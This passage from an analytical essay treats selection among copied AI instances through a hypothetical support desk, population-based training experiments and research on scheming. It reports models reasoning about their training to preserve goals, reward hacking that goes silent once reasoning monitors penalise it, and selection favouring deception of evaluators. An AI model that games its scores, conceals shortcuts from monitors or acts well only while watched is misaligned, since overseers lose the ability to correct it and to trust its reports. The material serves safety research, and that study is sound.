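Copying the top tenth leaves the desk with 100 different folders instead of 1,000, and they are more alike. In the worked example, the variance in skill falls from 1 to 0.63 after one round. Skill and influence also become negatively correlated, because an instance weak in one needed more of the other to reach the top tenth. Luck varies as much as before, so heritability drops from 0.56 to 0.40.

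The next round therefore achieves less. If the instances learn nothing between rounds and the distribution stays roughly normal, skill rises by about 0.73 in the second round and 0.52 in the third. Influence keeps rising a quarter as fast as skill. Progress eventually stops because copying can't produce a better folder than the best one that already exists. Among 1,000 instances, the best folder is about 3.6 points above average in skill and influence combined.

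Selection can increase variation at first. Ahmed and colleagues show that it increases the variance in growth rates when their distribution has a long upper tail, meaning that a few types do far better than the rest. The refund method that one instance in 1,000 discovered is an example. While it spreads, the instances differ more in how they handle refunds than they did at the start, but once they all have it, that variation is gone.

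For the desk to keep gaining 1.17 points of skill every round, each week's learning has to restore the 0.37 of variance that selection removed. If new notes add only 0.1 a week to the inherited variance, the inherited gain settles at about 0.6 points per round, down from 1.46 in the first round. How fast selection raises skill in the long run therefore depends heavily on how differently the instances keep learning.

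### Small deployments and noisy scores

These figures are averages, and chance matters more in a small deployment. If the order-number note had no effect on the score, its 50 carriers would average five of the top 100 places. They would often take three or seven instead, which would move the note's share of the desk to 3% or 7%. Biologists call this random change drift. To separate drift from selection, Gardner uses the number of copies an instance could be expected to leave instead of the number it actually left.

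Drift would take about 77 rounds to remove half of the variation in a useless note on a desk of 1,000, but only three to four rounds on a desk of 50 that copies its best five instances ten times each. The small desk soon becomes uniform in many habits that nobody chose and that never affected a score.

Small numbers also make it harder to pick good instances. If a company runs ten instances and copies only the top scorer, the expected gain in skill is still about one point. But roughly one time in nine, the top scorer is less skilled than the average instance, and the company then copies its folder to the whole desk.

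An operator can reduce the effect of luck by scoring instances for longer before each round of copying. Using four weeks of scores instead of one would cut the variance of luck from 1 to 0.25, if each week brings new customers, and raise the gain in skill from 1.17 to 1.43 per round. Two weekly rounds would gain about 1.9 in half the time, so weekly copying works better in this example. Longer scoring would make more sense on the desk of ten, where a single bad choice affects all ten instances. It doesn't help with influence, because influence is a lasting property of the instance and averaging over more customers measures it more accurately, as it does skill. The gain in influence rises to 0.36 per round, which is still a quarter of the gain in skill.

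### Keeping, extra work and averaging

An operator can favour good instances without copying them. The Price equation also covers such practices, provided that descendants are clearly defined. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines an individual's fitness as its number of offspring, plus one if the individual itself survives. Under this definition, keeping an instance running is selection by survival. If the company ended the 900 lowest scorers and carried on with 100 instances, mean skill would rise by the full 1.17 points without any copying. Hajduk and colleagues treated the wrens' survival in the same way, using only the selection term because there was no new generation and therefore no transmission.

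Usually, though, the company needs all 1,000 places filled. If it fills them with fresh instances from the checkpoint, and these learn as much in a week as the first batch did, the 100 survivors' lead of 1.17 is averaged over all 1,000 instances. Mean skill is then only about 0.12 higher than a week earlier. Copying has ten times the effect because the other 900 instances also get the survivors' notes.

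Sending more customers to the best instances leaves every *w* at 1, so the selection term is zero. This becomes selection if the extra work affects later copying. For example, if the company copies instances according to the total number of problems they solve, an early lucky streak brings an instance more customers and then more copies.

An instance's traffic also serves as *w* if the company trains a shared model on all the instances' conversations, even though no instance is copied. An instance with ten times the traffic supplies ten times as many examples, so its habits weigh ten times as much in the update.

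Some operators may prefer to merge what instances have learned. Suppose each instance has its own adapter, and the operator averages the adapters, weighted by each instance's score, and gives the result to every instance. Frank describes this performance-weighted pooling as another form of heritable learning. If each adapter's weight equals the number of copies it would have received, the average adapter is exactly the same after merging as after copying.

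The instances may still behave differently under copying and averaging, because a network's behaviour isn't a simple sum of its weights. If only one of the 100 winners has the new refund method in its adapter, copying gives ten instances the method at full strength, while averaging gives all 1,000 a version at one-hundredth of the strength, which may have no visible effect. Averaging would also dilute a harmful habit that only one winner has, but it would leave a habit that all the winners share intact.

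Merging also removes the differences between instances. The desk in the worked example still has more than half of its inherited variance after one round of copying, but none after merging, so the next round can act only on differences that come from what the instances learn in the meantime.

### How much information a ranking supplies

Selection can also be measured in bits, each enough to halve the possibilities. Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive to reproduce. That is one child in eight, or three bits of selection. Copying the top tenth supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per round. If luck plays no part, three rounds supply about ten bits, which is just enough to single out one folder among 1,000 and make the desk uniform.

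How strictly this limits evolution is disputed. Yudkowsky used the limit to calculate that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes, then withdrew the figure when a simulation didn't match it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain much of the confusion in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure the cost of selection as the average of *w* log₂ *w*, where *w* is the expected relative fitness of each type. This cost can't exceed 3.3 bits when the fittest type leaves ten times the average number of copies. They prove that the information a population of *N* asexual individuals gains each generation is at most *N* times this cost. For the desk, the limit would be about 3,300 bits.

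Selection approaches the large allowance only when it is weak and many small biases add up across the population. When selection is very strong, the yield falls to as little as one bit per unit of cost. A desk that discards nine-tenths of its instances every week and copies whole folders is probably close to the very strong extreme, so 3.3 bits is a reasonable ceiling for it. Luck lowers the figure further, and in the worked example the measure that Hledík and colleagues use comes to about 1.35 bits.

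Learning takes in far more information than selection does. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about three bits of storage capacity for every token (a word or part of one) of its training data. By that rough standard, a round of selection on the desk is worth about one token of ordinary training. Even reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, takes in more than selection. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says it yields roughly one bit per episode. If each of the 1,000 instances had 200 conversations a week, training on every customer's rating could draw on up to 200,000 bits, while the weekly ranking reduces the same ratings to 3.3 bits.

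### Whether learning swamps selection

One might conclude that selection among learners hardly matters. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* compares learning with selection in animals. Each generation goes through many billions of steps of learning, then dies and what it learned is lost, while selection slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. On the support desk, what the instances learn survives, so learning should account for an even larger share of what they can do.

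But a few bits can have large effects when they choose between complicated things. Picking one of ten finished books takes 3.3 bits, however long the books are. Similarly, the ranking only has to select among notes that the instances have already written. Reinforcement learning shows that sparse feedback can be effective in practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why reinforcement learning works so well on language models when a single reward, often just pass or fail, may have to cover an attempt hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

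The Price equation also shows where selection can outweigh learning. If every instance gains three points of skill a week from experience, the 1.17 points from copying are a useful but smaller addition. With influence on the grader, however, some instances might pick up flattering habits during the week while others lose them, so that the average learned change is zero. Learning then adds variation in influence without changing the average, and the whole shift in the average comes from copying.

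Mean influence would rise by 2.9 points in ten rounds if it rose by 0.29 points per round and the variation were fully renewed each time. That is almost six of the original standard deviations, while the most influential of the first 1,000 instances would have been a little over three above the mean. To keep mean influence steady, learning would have to lower the average copy's influence by about 0.29 points a week.

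## What selection among learners rewards that learning alone does not

Copying can spread a habit even when every instance's own learning discourages it. Between rounds of copying, each instance adjusts its behaviour after feedback on its latest conversation, so its learning depends on what a single action earned. The operator then ranks the instances by total score and copies some of them. That score includes the effects of an instance's earlier actions on the work it received later.

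Suppose each instance on the support desk has its own regular customers. Half their problems are easy, and every instance solves 90% of those. The other half are hard, and a careful instance solves 50% of them, so it scores 70% overall. A curt instance solves only 40% of the hard problems, but many of the customers it disappoints stop writing. By midweek, four-fifths of the problems it receives are easy. It scores 65% in the first half of the week and 80% in the second, or 72.5% overall if the volume of work stays the same. Feedback on single conversations always counts against curtness, because curt answers to hard questions fail more often. The curt instance still ranks higher for the week, and copying it spreads the curtness.

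The outer loop can favour an instance that gets rid of difficult customers, even if the instance never planned to. It can likewise favour helpful behaviour whose benefits come later, such as taking extra time to teach customers how to fix their routers.

### Population-based training

Engineers built these two loops into the training of neural networks well before the current generation of AI agents. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a better way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network trains. One of these is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Their method trains a population of networks in parallel, and each member repeats a cycle:

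1. Step: ordinary training adjusts the member's weights, using its current hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate: the method scores the member on the measure the engineers care about.
3. Ready: after enough training for real learning to have occurred, the member becomes eligible for comparison. In the game experiments, this took one to ten million steps of play.
4. Exploit: in one common version, a member in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a random member of the top 20%.
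5. Explore: the method changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

The first step is the inner loop, and the rest are the outer loop. A copy receives the original's trained weights, so it inherits what the original learned, as on the support desk.

The two loops can also have different targets. In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained pairs of networks, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The inner loop trained each network to beat the other. The outer loop selected pairs by a version of the Inception score, a standard measure of image quality that the inner loop did not use. The best standard Inception score was 6.89, compared with 6.45 for a well-tuned conventional method. The engineers wanted this result, but an outer loop can also reward something nobody intended the networks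 to learn.

Population-based training also worked well in games. On a set of 3D tasks, its best agent averaged 106% of human level, compared with 93% for the best of the same number of agents run with random hyperparameters. Part of the gain came from luck, because when an agent happened to explore in a useful direction, the method soon copied that agent to other members of the population. This kind of luck is heritable, unlike the luck of getting easy customers, because an agent that stumbles on a reward can learn from it, and its copies keep what it learned.

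The method is known to favour quick gains. Jaderberg and colleagues call it greedy and report that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck on mediocre solutions, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent improvement. In the family trees they drew for two experiments, every final agent descended from the same initial agent. Several other lineages survived for a long time before dying out, and a lineage can't return once it has died out.

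*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this greediness can lead to low performance later in training. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run before lowering it. Lowering it early can improve the current score but reduce later progress, and a method that copies the current best performers will tend to lower it early. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) attributes the problem to replacing agents before they can escape a poor solution. Its remedy is to run subpopulations that compare their members at different intervals.

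An outer loop can therefore reward benefits that appear too late for a single training step to capture, but it can still miss those that appear after instances are ranked. If teaching customers to fix their routers lowers an instance's score for two weeks and raises it for the next ten, selection by weekly ranking may remove that instance before its score rises, whereas a quarterly ranking could favour it.

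### A test with two opposing incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether adding an outer loop could make learners exploit their influence on their own future inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as the curt instance's easier queue. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They worried that a developer could rely on an incentive staying hidden and then expose it by changing the training method, without changing the score.

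In their first test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Guessing zero for both always minimized the expected error in the current round. But if the learner guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removed the first number's variance from the error in the next.

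The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. The agent couldn't see that move, but its reward depended on it:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting increases the agent's current reward by half a point, whatever it did last time, but cooperating adds a full point to its next reward. The inner loop gave no weight to future rewards, so it should have led the agent to defect.

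If the agent cooperates with probability *p* in every round, its average reward is

*p* − *p*/2 − 1/2 = (*p* − 1)/2.

The first *p* comes from having cooperated in the previous round, and −*p*/2 is the reward lost by cooperating now. With the previous move held fixed, increasing *p* lowers the current reward at a rate of 1/2, but across agents that keep their habits, it raises the average reward at the same rate. The inner loop responds to the first relationship and the outer loop to the second, so the same reward table favors a lower *p* in the inner loop and a higher *p* in the outer loop.

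Agents trained by ordinary learning passed both tests, almost never pursuing the hidden incentive. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often failed. Across populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and frequent copying gives selection more chances to spread that agent before it learns to defect in the inner loop.

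Copying after every step can favour an investment in the next one, even though the outer loop compared only the agents' latest rewards and defecting pays more on any single step. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and its latest reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents and no inner loop. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 on the first step, so another agent copies it. From the second step on, the original defector earns −1/2, and its copy earns the same one step later, while the cooperators still earn 0. Following the table further shows that the cooperators replace both defectors by the end of the fifth step.

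Two control experiments separated the possible causes. In the first, the outer loop used reinforcement learning on the total reward over several steps, without copying winners. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer time horizon can be enough by itself. The second had no outer loop. Its agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and gave no weight to future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, because its estimates confused the effect of its current move with that of its previous one. This required a special starting condition, without which the agent always learned to defect, but it means that some learning methods can produce the behaviour without selection among learners.

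### A simulated news service

The third experiment was closer to a commercial deployment. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and chose which article to show at the top. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in its topic. Users who were interested in the top article became more likely to return, while others gradually left.

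The population had 20 networks, each with its own simulated audience. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced low-accuracy networks with copies of high-accuracy ones. It did not change the hyperparameters in this experiment, so copying whole learners was the only addition to ordinary learning, as on the support desk.

Copying made the networks more accurate and sped up their training. In 20 paired trials, it also made the mix of users and their interests shift faster, and interests shifted more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single user type. The score counted correct predictions, whether a network made them by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

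The simulation was built so that recommendations changed the audience, and the audience shifted even without copying. Populations with copying caused less shift than those without it at low accuracy, and more only once accuracy passed 60%. Krueger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the mix changing faster than individual interests.

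### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates still gives up reward, but the next agent to arrive gets the benefit. In the formula above, the first *p* becomes the other agents' average rate of cooperation. An agent's own cooperation then only lowers its reward, so the outer loop has no basis for favouring it.

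In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary learning. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift when the outer loop was present, and it made learning worse when the outer loop was absent. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to that setting because the audiences diverge, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another.

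The support desk could apply the same idea by assigning customers to a random instance each time they write. Driving customers away would then make the work easier for all 1,000 instances equally. The curt instance would still solve fewer hard problems than its neighbours, so it would lose its advantage in the ranking. But instances would also lose the benefit of knowing their regular customers, and those that had specialised in refunds or routers would often get cases outside their specialty. Random assignment also wouldn't remove an advantage that an instance gains within a single conversation, for example by misleading the customer who rates it.

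### Later tests and language models

The learners in these experiments were tiny by today's standards. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the news recommender had one hidden layer of 100 units. The experiments established that an outer loop can reverse the behavior that learning alone produces, but not how often this would happen among language-model agents doing varied work.

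More recent experiments have tested parts of the process. The workflow search by Shao and colleagues selected by results but didn't isolate delayed benefits. Vaid's experiments tracked how cheating spread by example, but they didn't copy whole agents. A direct modern version of the 2020 tests would give learning agents an action that puts them at a disadvantage now but improves their later inputs, then compare deployments with and without copying.

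*AI mistake seeding* describes a case that such a test could use. Suppose an automated grader gives a higher score to a model that corrects an error than to one that was right from the start. If training rewards only the final reply, the model may learn to correct errors but gets no credit for having made them. An outer loop that compares models over several rounds could favour those that make correctable mistakes. As in the prisoner's dilemma test, the model would give up some reward early and gain more later, but no experiment has yet shown this happening.

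### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a general way to reason about such effects. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. A pattern can be as narrow as closing every bracket in a program or as broad as pursuing a high reward. Its influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. Selection increases a pattern's influence when the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected.

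To use the model, an analyst draws a causal diagram that ends with a pattern's influence after release. For a coding agent, the chain might run from its actions to passed tests, then to reward, then to a training update that strengthens whatever produced those actions. The analyst then locates the pattern's goal on the diagram. A pattern that aims for passed tests will usually gain influence. One that aims for a high number in the reward log gains influence if the agent can raise that number only by passing tests, but not if it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training.

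The model identifies three kinds of pattern that could be selected as strongly as possible:

- Fitness-seekers pursue selection itself or something close to it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue some later goal and seek selection because it gives them the influence to achieve that goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives and habits that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

On the support desk, a fitness-seeker would aim for a high weekly score. A schemer might want something outside the desk and value being copied as a way to get it. A kludge might be a set of notes about order numbers, early apologies and short replies that happen to correlate with good ratings. All three could get the same score, so the ranking wouldn't distinguish them. But they might behave very differently if the company changed the criterion or gave the instances new powers.

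One early objection was that the model separates training from deployment, while a continual learner has no clear boundary between them. The reply was to ask about a pattern's influence at a particular time instead of after release. With this change, the model fits the support desk fairly well. Patterns can gain influence through copying as well as through what each instance learns, and an analyst can ask which patterns would be common after ten weekly rounds.

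The paper lists several of its own omissions. The most important may be reflection, since an AI that thinks carefully about its own goals could change them for reasons unrelated to selection. According to a later clarification, reflection might even be the main source of AI motives. The basic diagram also leaves out the spread of habits between instances and the tests developers use to decide whether to release a model. It assumes the AI understands the consequences of its actions fairly well, and it handles path dependence poorly. For example, if early training penalises a shortcut, the system may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. If advanced AIs one day shape their successors' motives in detail, a simple account of selection may not be much use.

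Critics have also questioned how much selection can explain. The first dangerous systems may be far from optimally adapted to their training, so habits from earlier training on human text could matter more. Developers shape models directly too, by training them on written descriptions of the character or principles they want. Proponents of the selection model largely accept this, treating selection as a crucial factor that doesn't override all others. In a deployment that has gone through only a few rounds of copying, the original checkpoint's behaviour probably still matters most.

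A further difficulty is that the definition of a motive is broad enough to describe any behaviour, because an analyst can always say that an AI wanted to do exactly what it did. Proponents of the model see this as useful, since goals and simple habits then fit into one framework. But it also makes after-the-fact explanations of behaviour weak evidence for the model. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues are better evidence because their reward rules gave a clear prediction in advance that learning would favour defection and copying would favour cooperation.

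### Models that reason about their own training

Some models now consider how their actions could affect later versions of themselves. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes examples from transcripts of standard behavioural tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasoned that its outputs might be used in training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in the future. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to become when choosing what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to elicit such reasoning.

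Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals intact and act on them after release. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how they expect it to affect future checkpoints, and that some describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

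Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and metagaming during reinforcement learning. Metagaming is reasoning about the test or training process around a task, such as what the grader wants. OpenAI saw elaborate metagaming in one of its models by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. The model's reasoning was sometimes so tangled that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in training or in an alignment test.

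None of this shows selection among learners. The GLM-5.3 transcripts come from tests of one released model, with no population of instances that had learned different things and no operator copying the best. They also don't show that the reasoning changed any later model. If the guess about the reasoning's origin is right, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to produce it. To demonstrate selection, researchers would need a population in which instances leave more copies because they reason this way, and the copies inherit the reasoning.

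Selection also doesn't require update-aware reasoning. The agents that learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma each had one adjustable number and no concept of a future. Update-aware reasoning could still change how selection works on a support desk, because an instance that understood the weekly ranking could adjust its behaviour so that it would be copied. A good score would then be weaker evidence of how the instance would behave when the ranking no longer mattered.

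## Selection by evaluators who can be misled

Customers decide which of the support desk's problems count as solved, so an instance scores well when customers believe it has helped them. They are usually right, but an instance that promises a refund within ten days can get a high mark the same afternoon, and the company may copy it before anyone checks whether the refund arrived. An instance that admits the refund might fail can get a lower mark for better work. Because selection depends on these marks, it spreads any behavior that raises them.

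How much harm gets through depends on how closely looking good tracks doing good. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gave each "belief" in a simulated AI model two numbers, one for how good it looks on a test and one for how much good it does. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the share of beliefs that look good but do harm is

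1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

If how good a belief looks is unrelated to how good it is, 25% of all beliefs look good but are harmful. If the correlation between the two (ρ) is 0.8, that share falls to about 10%. Half of all beliefs look good, so even at 0.8, about one in five of the beliefs that look good is harmful.

Under these bell curves, an operator could remove most harmful beliefs by accepting only very high scores. That doesn't work if some harmful beliefs look as good as the best ones, and Eicher's later simulations add a cluster of such beliefs. With that cluster and a steady supply of new beliefs, the strongest selection raised the average test score to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without new beliefs. The models' actual benefit fell slightly as selection got stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. The beliefs are only pairs of numbers, so the simulation illustrates the logic but doesn't estimate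 the effect in real AI systems.

### Why removing visible faults favours hidden ones

A company might respond by looking for bad behaviour and ending the instances responsible. Suppose 100 of the desk's 1,000 instances take shortcuts, such as closing cases they haven't fixed, and 80 of the 100 mention it in their notes. A weekly review catches 90% of those 80 and 10% of the other 20, and the company ends them before it makes any copies. Those the review misses each leave three times as many copies as an instance that takes no shortcuts, because shortcuts raise the score.

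| Week | Open | Silent | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 74 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 | 138 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 304 | 32 |

By the third week, 145 instances are taking shortcuts, but the review catches only about a quarter as many instances as at the start, a drop that could be mistaken for success. The review does slow the spread. Without it, three-quarters of the desk would be taking shortcuts by week four, instead of just under a third. But nearly all the remaining shortcut-taking instances are of the kind the review can't detect.

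Google found a similar effect in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, as described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Over the course of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

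If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging by the model's vocabulary would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was one small run outside the training of any production model, and it trained a single model without copying any instances.

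On the support desk, not mentioning a shortcut would have a disadvantage that it doesn't have in training. If instances pass on only their notes, a shortcut that an instance never writes down doesn't reach its copies. Selection would then favour notes that lead to the shortcut without naming it, such as advice to close quiet cases quickly. Instances that pass on adapters or full weights can pass on the shortcut without writing it down.

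Penalising visible faults can sometimes help. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that adding a monitor of a model's reasoning to its training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents as long as optimisation was light. The paper also finds that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective for catching reward hacking than looking only at its actions. An operator who selects instances by their reasoning risks losing this advantage. It may be wiser to read instances' notes to find out which shortcuts raise their scores, and then change the scoring so that those shortcuts no longer work.

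### Harris's tree of programs

The calculations for the support desk cover a few rounds. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies the long-run outcome of such a process when AI programs design their own successors and humans decide which ones to run.

In the model, program *m* designs program *n* with probability *Q*ₙₘ. Humans don't control these probabilities, which follow from how the program works. They do control its fitness *f*ₘ, the amount of computing resources they allot to its descendants. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the next generation contains

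*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

Dividing by the total gives each program's share of the population. The programs form an infinite branching tree, and evolution never returns to an earlier program.

This last feature is the main departure from biology, where mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a steady state. Even there, the fittest type doesn't always win. Harris gives a formula for a population around a bell-shaped peak of fitness, where mutation keeps pushing offspring off the top. With two inherited traits, the population grows each generation by a factor of

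*f*max × 2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)),

where ν is the variance that mutation adds, divided by the square of the peak's width. A peak of height 2 with ν = 1 gives a factor of 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has ν = 0.01 and gives 0.90, so its population comes to dominate. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses support it. Something similar could happen on the support desk if a brilliant folder was easily spoiled by a week of new notes, while the copies of a duller one stayed reliable.

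Fitness need not rise among programs that design their successors. If each program designs exactly one successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero. Selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from.

What counts in the long run is a quantity Harris calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program *n*, follow all its descendants for *s* generations, and call their total amount *Z*ₙ(*s*). The lineage exponent is

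*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞.

A program's lineage exponent is its lineage's long-run growth factor per generation, or the geometric mean over generations of its descendants' average fitness. Suppose one program has fitness 3 and its descendants all have fitness 1, while another has fitness 1 and its descendants all have fitness 2. After one generation, the first leads by 3 to 1. After three, the second leads by 4 to 3, and its lineage keeps doubling every generation while the first's stays the same size. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. An operator who ranked the programs by immediate results would wrongly pick the first, which has the lower exponent.

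A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's. If every exponent exists, the share of any branch with a lower exponent than the original program shrinks towards zero, even if the branch has many descendants for a while. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has one better and one worse child, and the differences halve with each generation. The first program has fitness 1, and its children have 1.5 and 0.5. Fitness can approach 2 only along the line that takes the better child every time. The first program's worse child can never have descendants with fitness above 1, so its branch dies out even if every later step in it is an improvement.

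### The condition that makes fitness reach its maximum

Harris looks for conditions that rule out decline. The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Under this condition, the long-run geometric mean of the population's average fitness is at least η*f*\*, where *f*\* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs can reach. If η is 0.1 and *f*\* is 10, this lower bound is only 1, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

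The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. Under this condition, if reachable fitness has a finite limit, average fitness converges to that limit and almost the entire population ends up close to it.

The proof sets a threshold *a* just below *f*\* and compares the growth of two groups, locked copies with fitness above *a* and all other programs. The first group contains lines that multiply by more than *a* every generation. The second can't grow faster than *a*. Programs with fitness of *a* or less can't, and unlocked programs above *a* lose at least a share η of their offspring to the first group, so their remaining offspring grow by at most (1 − η)*f*\*, which is below *a* if the threshold is high enough. The first group therefore takes over, and since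 *a* can be arbitrarily close to *f*\*, average fitness approaches *f*\*.

Locked copies therefore eventually make up almost the whole population, and they have stopped designing anything new. The result also depends on fitness having an upper limit. If fitness can grow without bound, the offspring of each new fittest program can far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even when most of those offspring are useless. The share of low-fitness programs can then repeatedly rise to nearly 1 − η of the population.

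Programs with high fitness may also not be very useful to people. Harris shows that expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness of programs at the top fitness if η-locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. That average need not be the highest usefulness available. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be terrible even when almost the whole population is near the top fitness.

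### Selection for capability and deception together

To study misled evaluators, Harris divides each program into a capability part *c* and a deception part *d*, and adds up what each contributes to fitness:

*f* = *f*C(*c*) + *f*D(*d*).

The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with limited fitness, the contributions from capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values. Any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable level of deception, so their sum is greatest when both are at their maximum. A population that approaches the highest sum must therefore approach both maxima.

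In this model, selection favours deception even when the reward for it is small. If deception can add at most 1 to fitness and capability can add 100, the population still ends up with all the deception that increases fitness, though it may take longer. Penalties don't necessarily change this if *f*D is the gain from deception minus the loss from getting caught. Selection then favours the form of deception with the highest net gain, which could well be one that evaluators seldom notice.

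The rectangle is a strong assumption. An instance on a support desk that spends time charming a customer has less time to fix the router, and its folder has limited room. Suppose the squares of the two contributions can't add up to more than 100. The highest total then comes from about 7.1 of each, compared with a possible 10 of capability alone, so selection would favor instances that give up some capability for deception. If the trade-off were linear and capability always added more to the total than the deception it displaced, the best mix would contain no deception. Harris's conclusion holds for traits that can increase without limiting each other, and it is unclear how far this is true of capability and deception in real systems.

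### How far the model carries over to copied instances

Harris calls the model "extremely simplified". It leaves out communication between AIs, alliances, strategic responses to other AIs or to people, and the merging or reuse of code from different branches. All of these matter on a support desk, where instances can read each other's notes, an operator can average their adapters, and an instance that understands the weekly ranking can adjust to it.

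The desk is an easier case in other ways. A copy starts out identical to its original, so *Q* describes only what another week of learning does to it. The company could also provide locking easily by switching off learning in one of every ten copies. Those copies would preserve what worked, including any misleading habits that had helped the original reach the top 100.

The theorem still doesn't apply as it stands. It assumes each program has a fixed fitness, but on the desk a program's fitness depends on its competitors. Customers' problems also change, so a locked folder that was excellent in January may be mediocre by June. Harris treats the population as infinitely divisible, so no good program in the model disappears through bad luck, and the convergence results don't establish how long convergence takes. The results are more useful as a warning about the direction of selection than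 as a forecast for a desk that runs ten or twenty rounds.

### Models trained for an audience's approval

Experiments can test whether approval rewards deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of the text. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and picked the version they preferred.

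El and Zou used two training methods. In the first, they kept the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, discarded the other, and trained the model to produce more like the one they kept. In the second, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience would think. Both methods changed only an adapter. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the results for harmful content.

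With text feedback, the results for false or misleading content were:

| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
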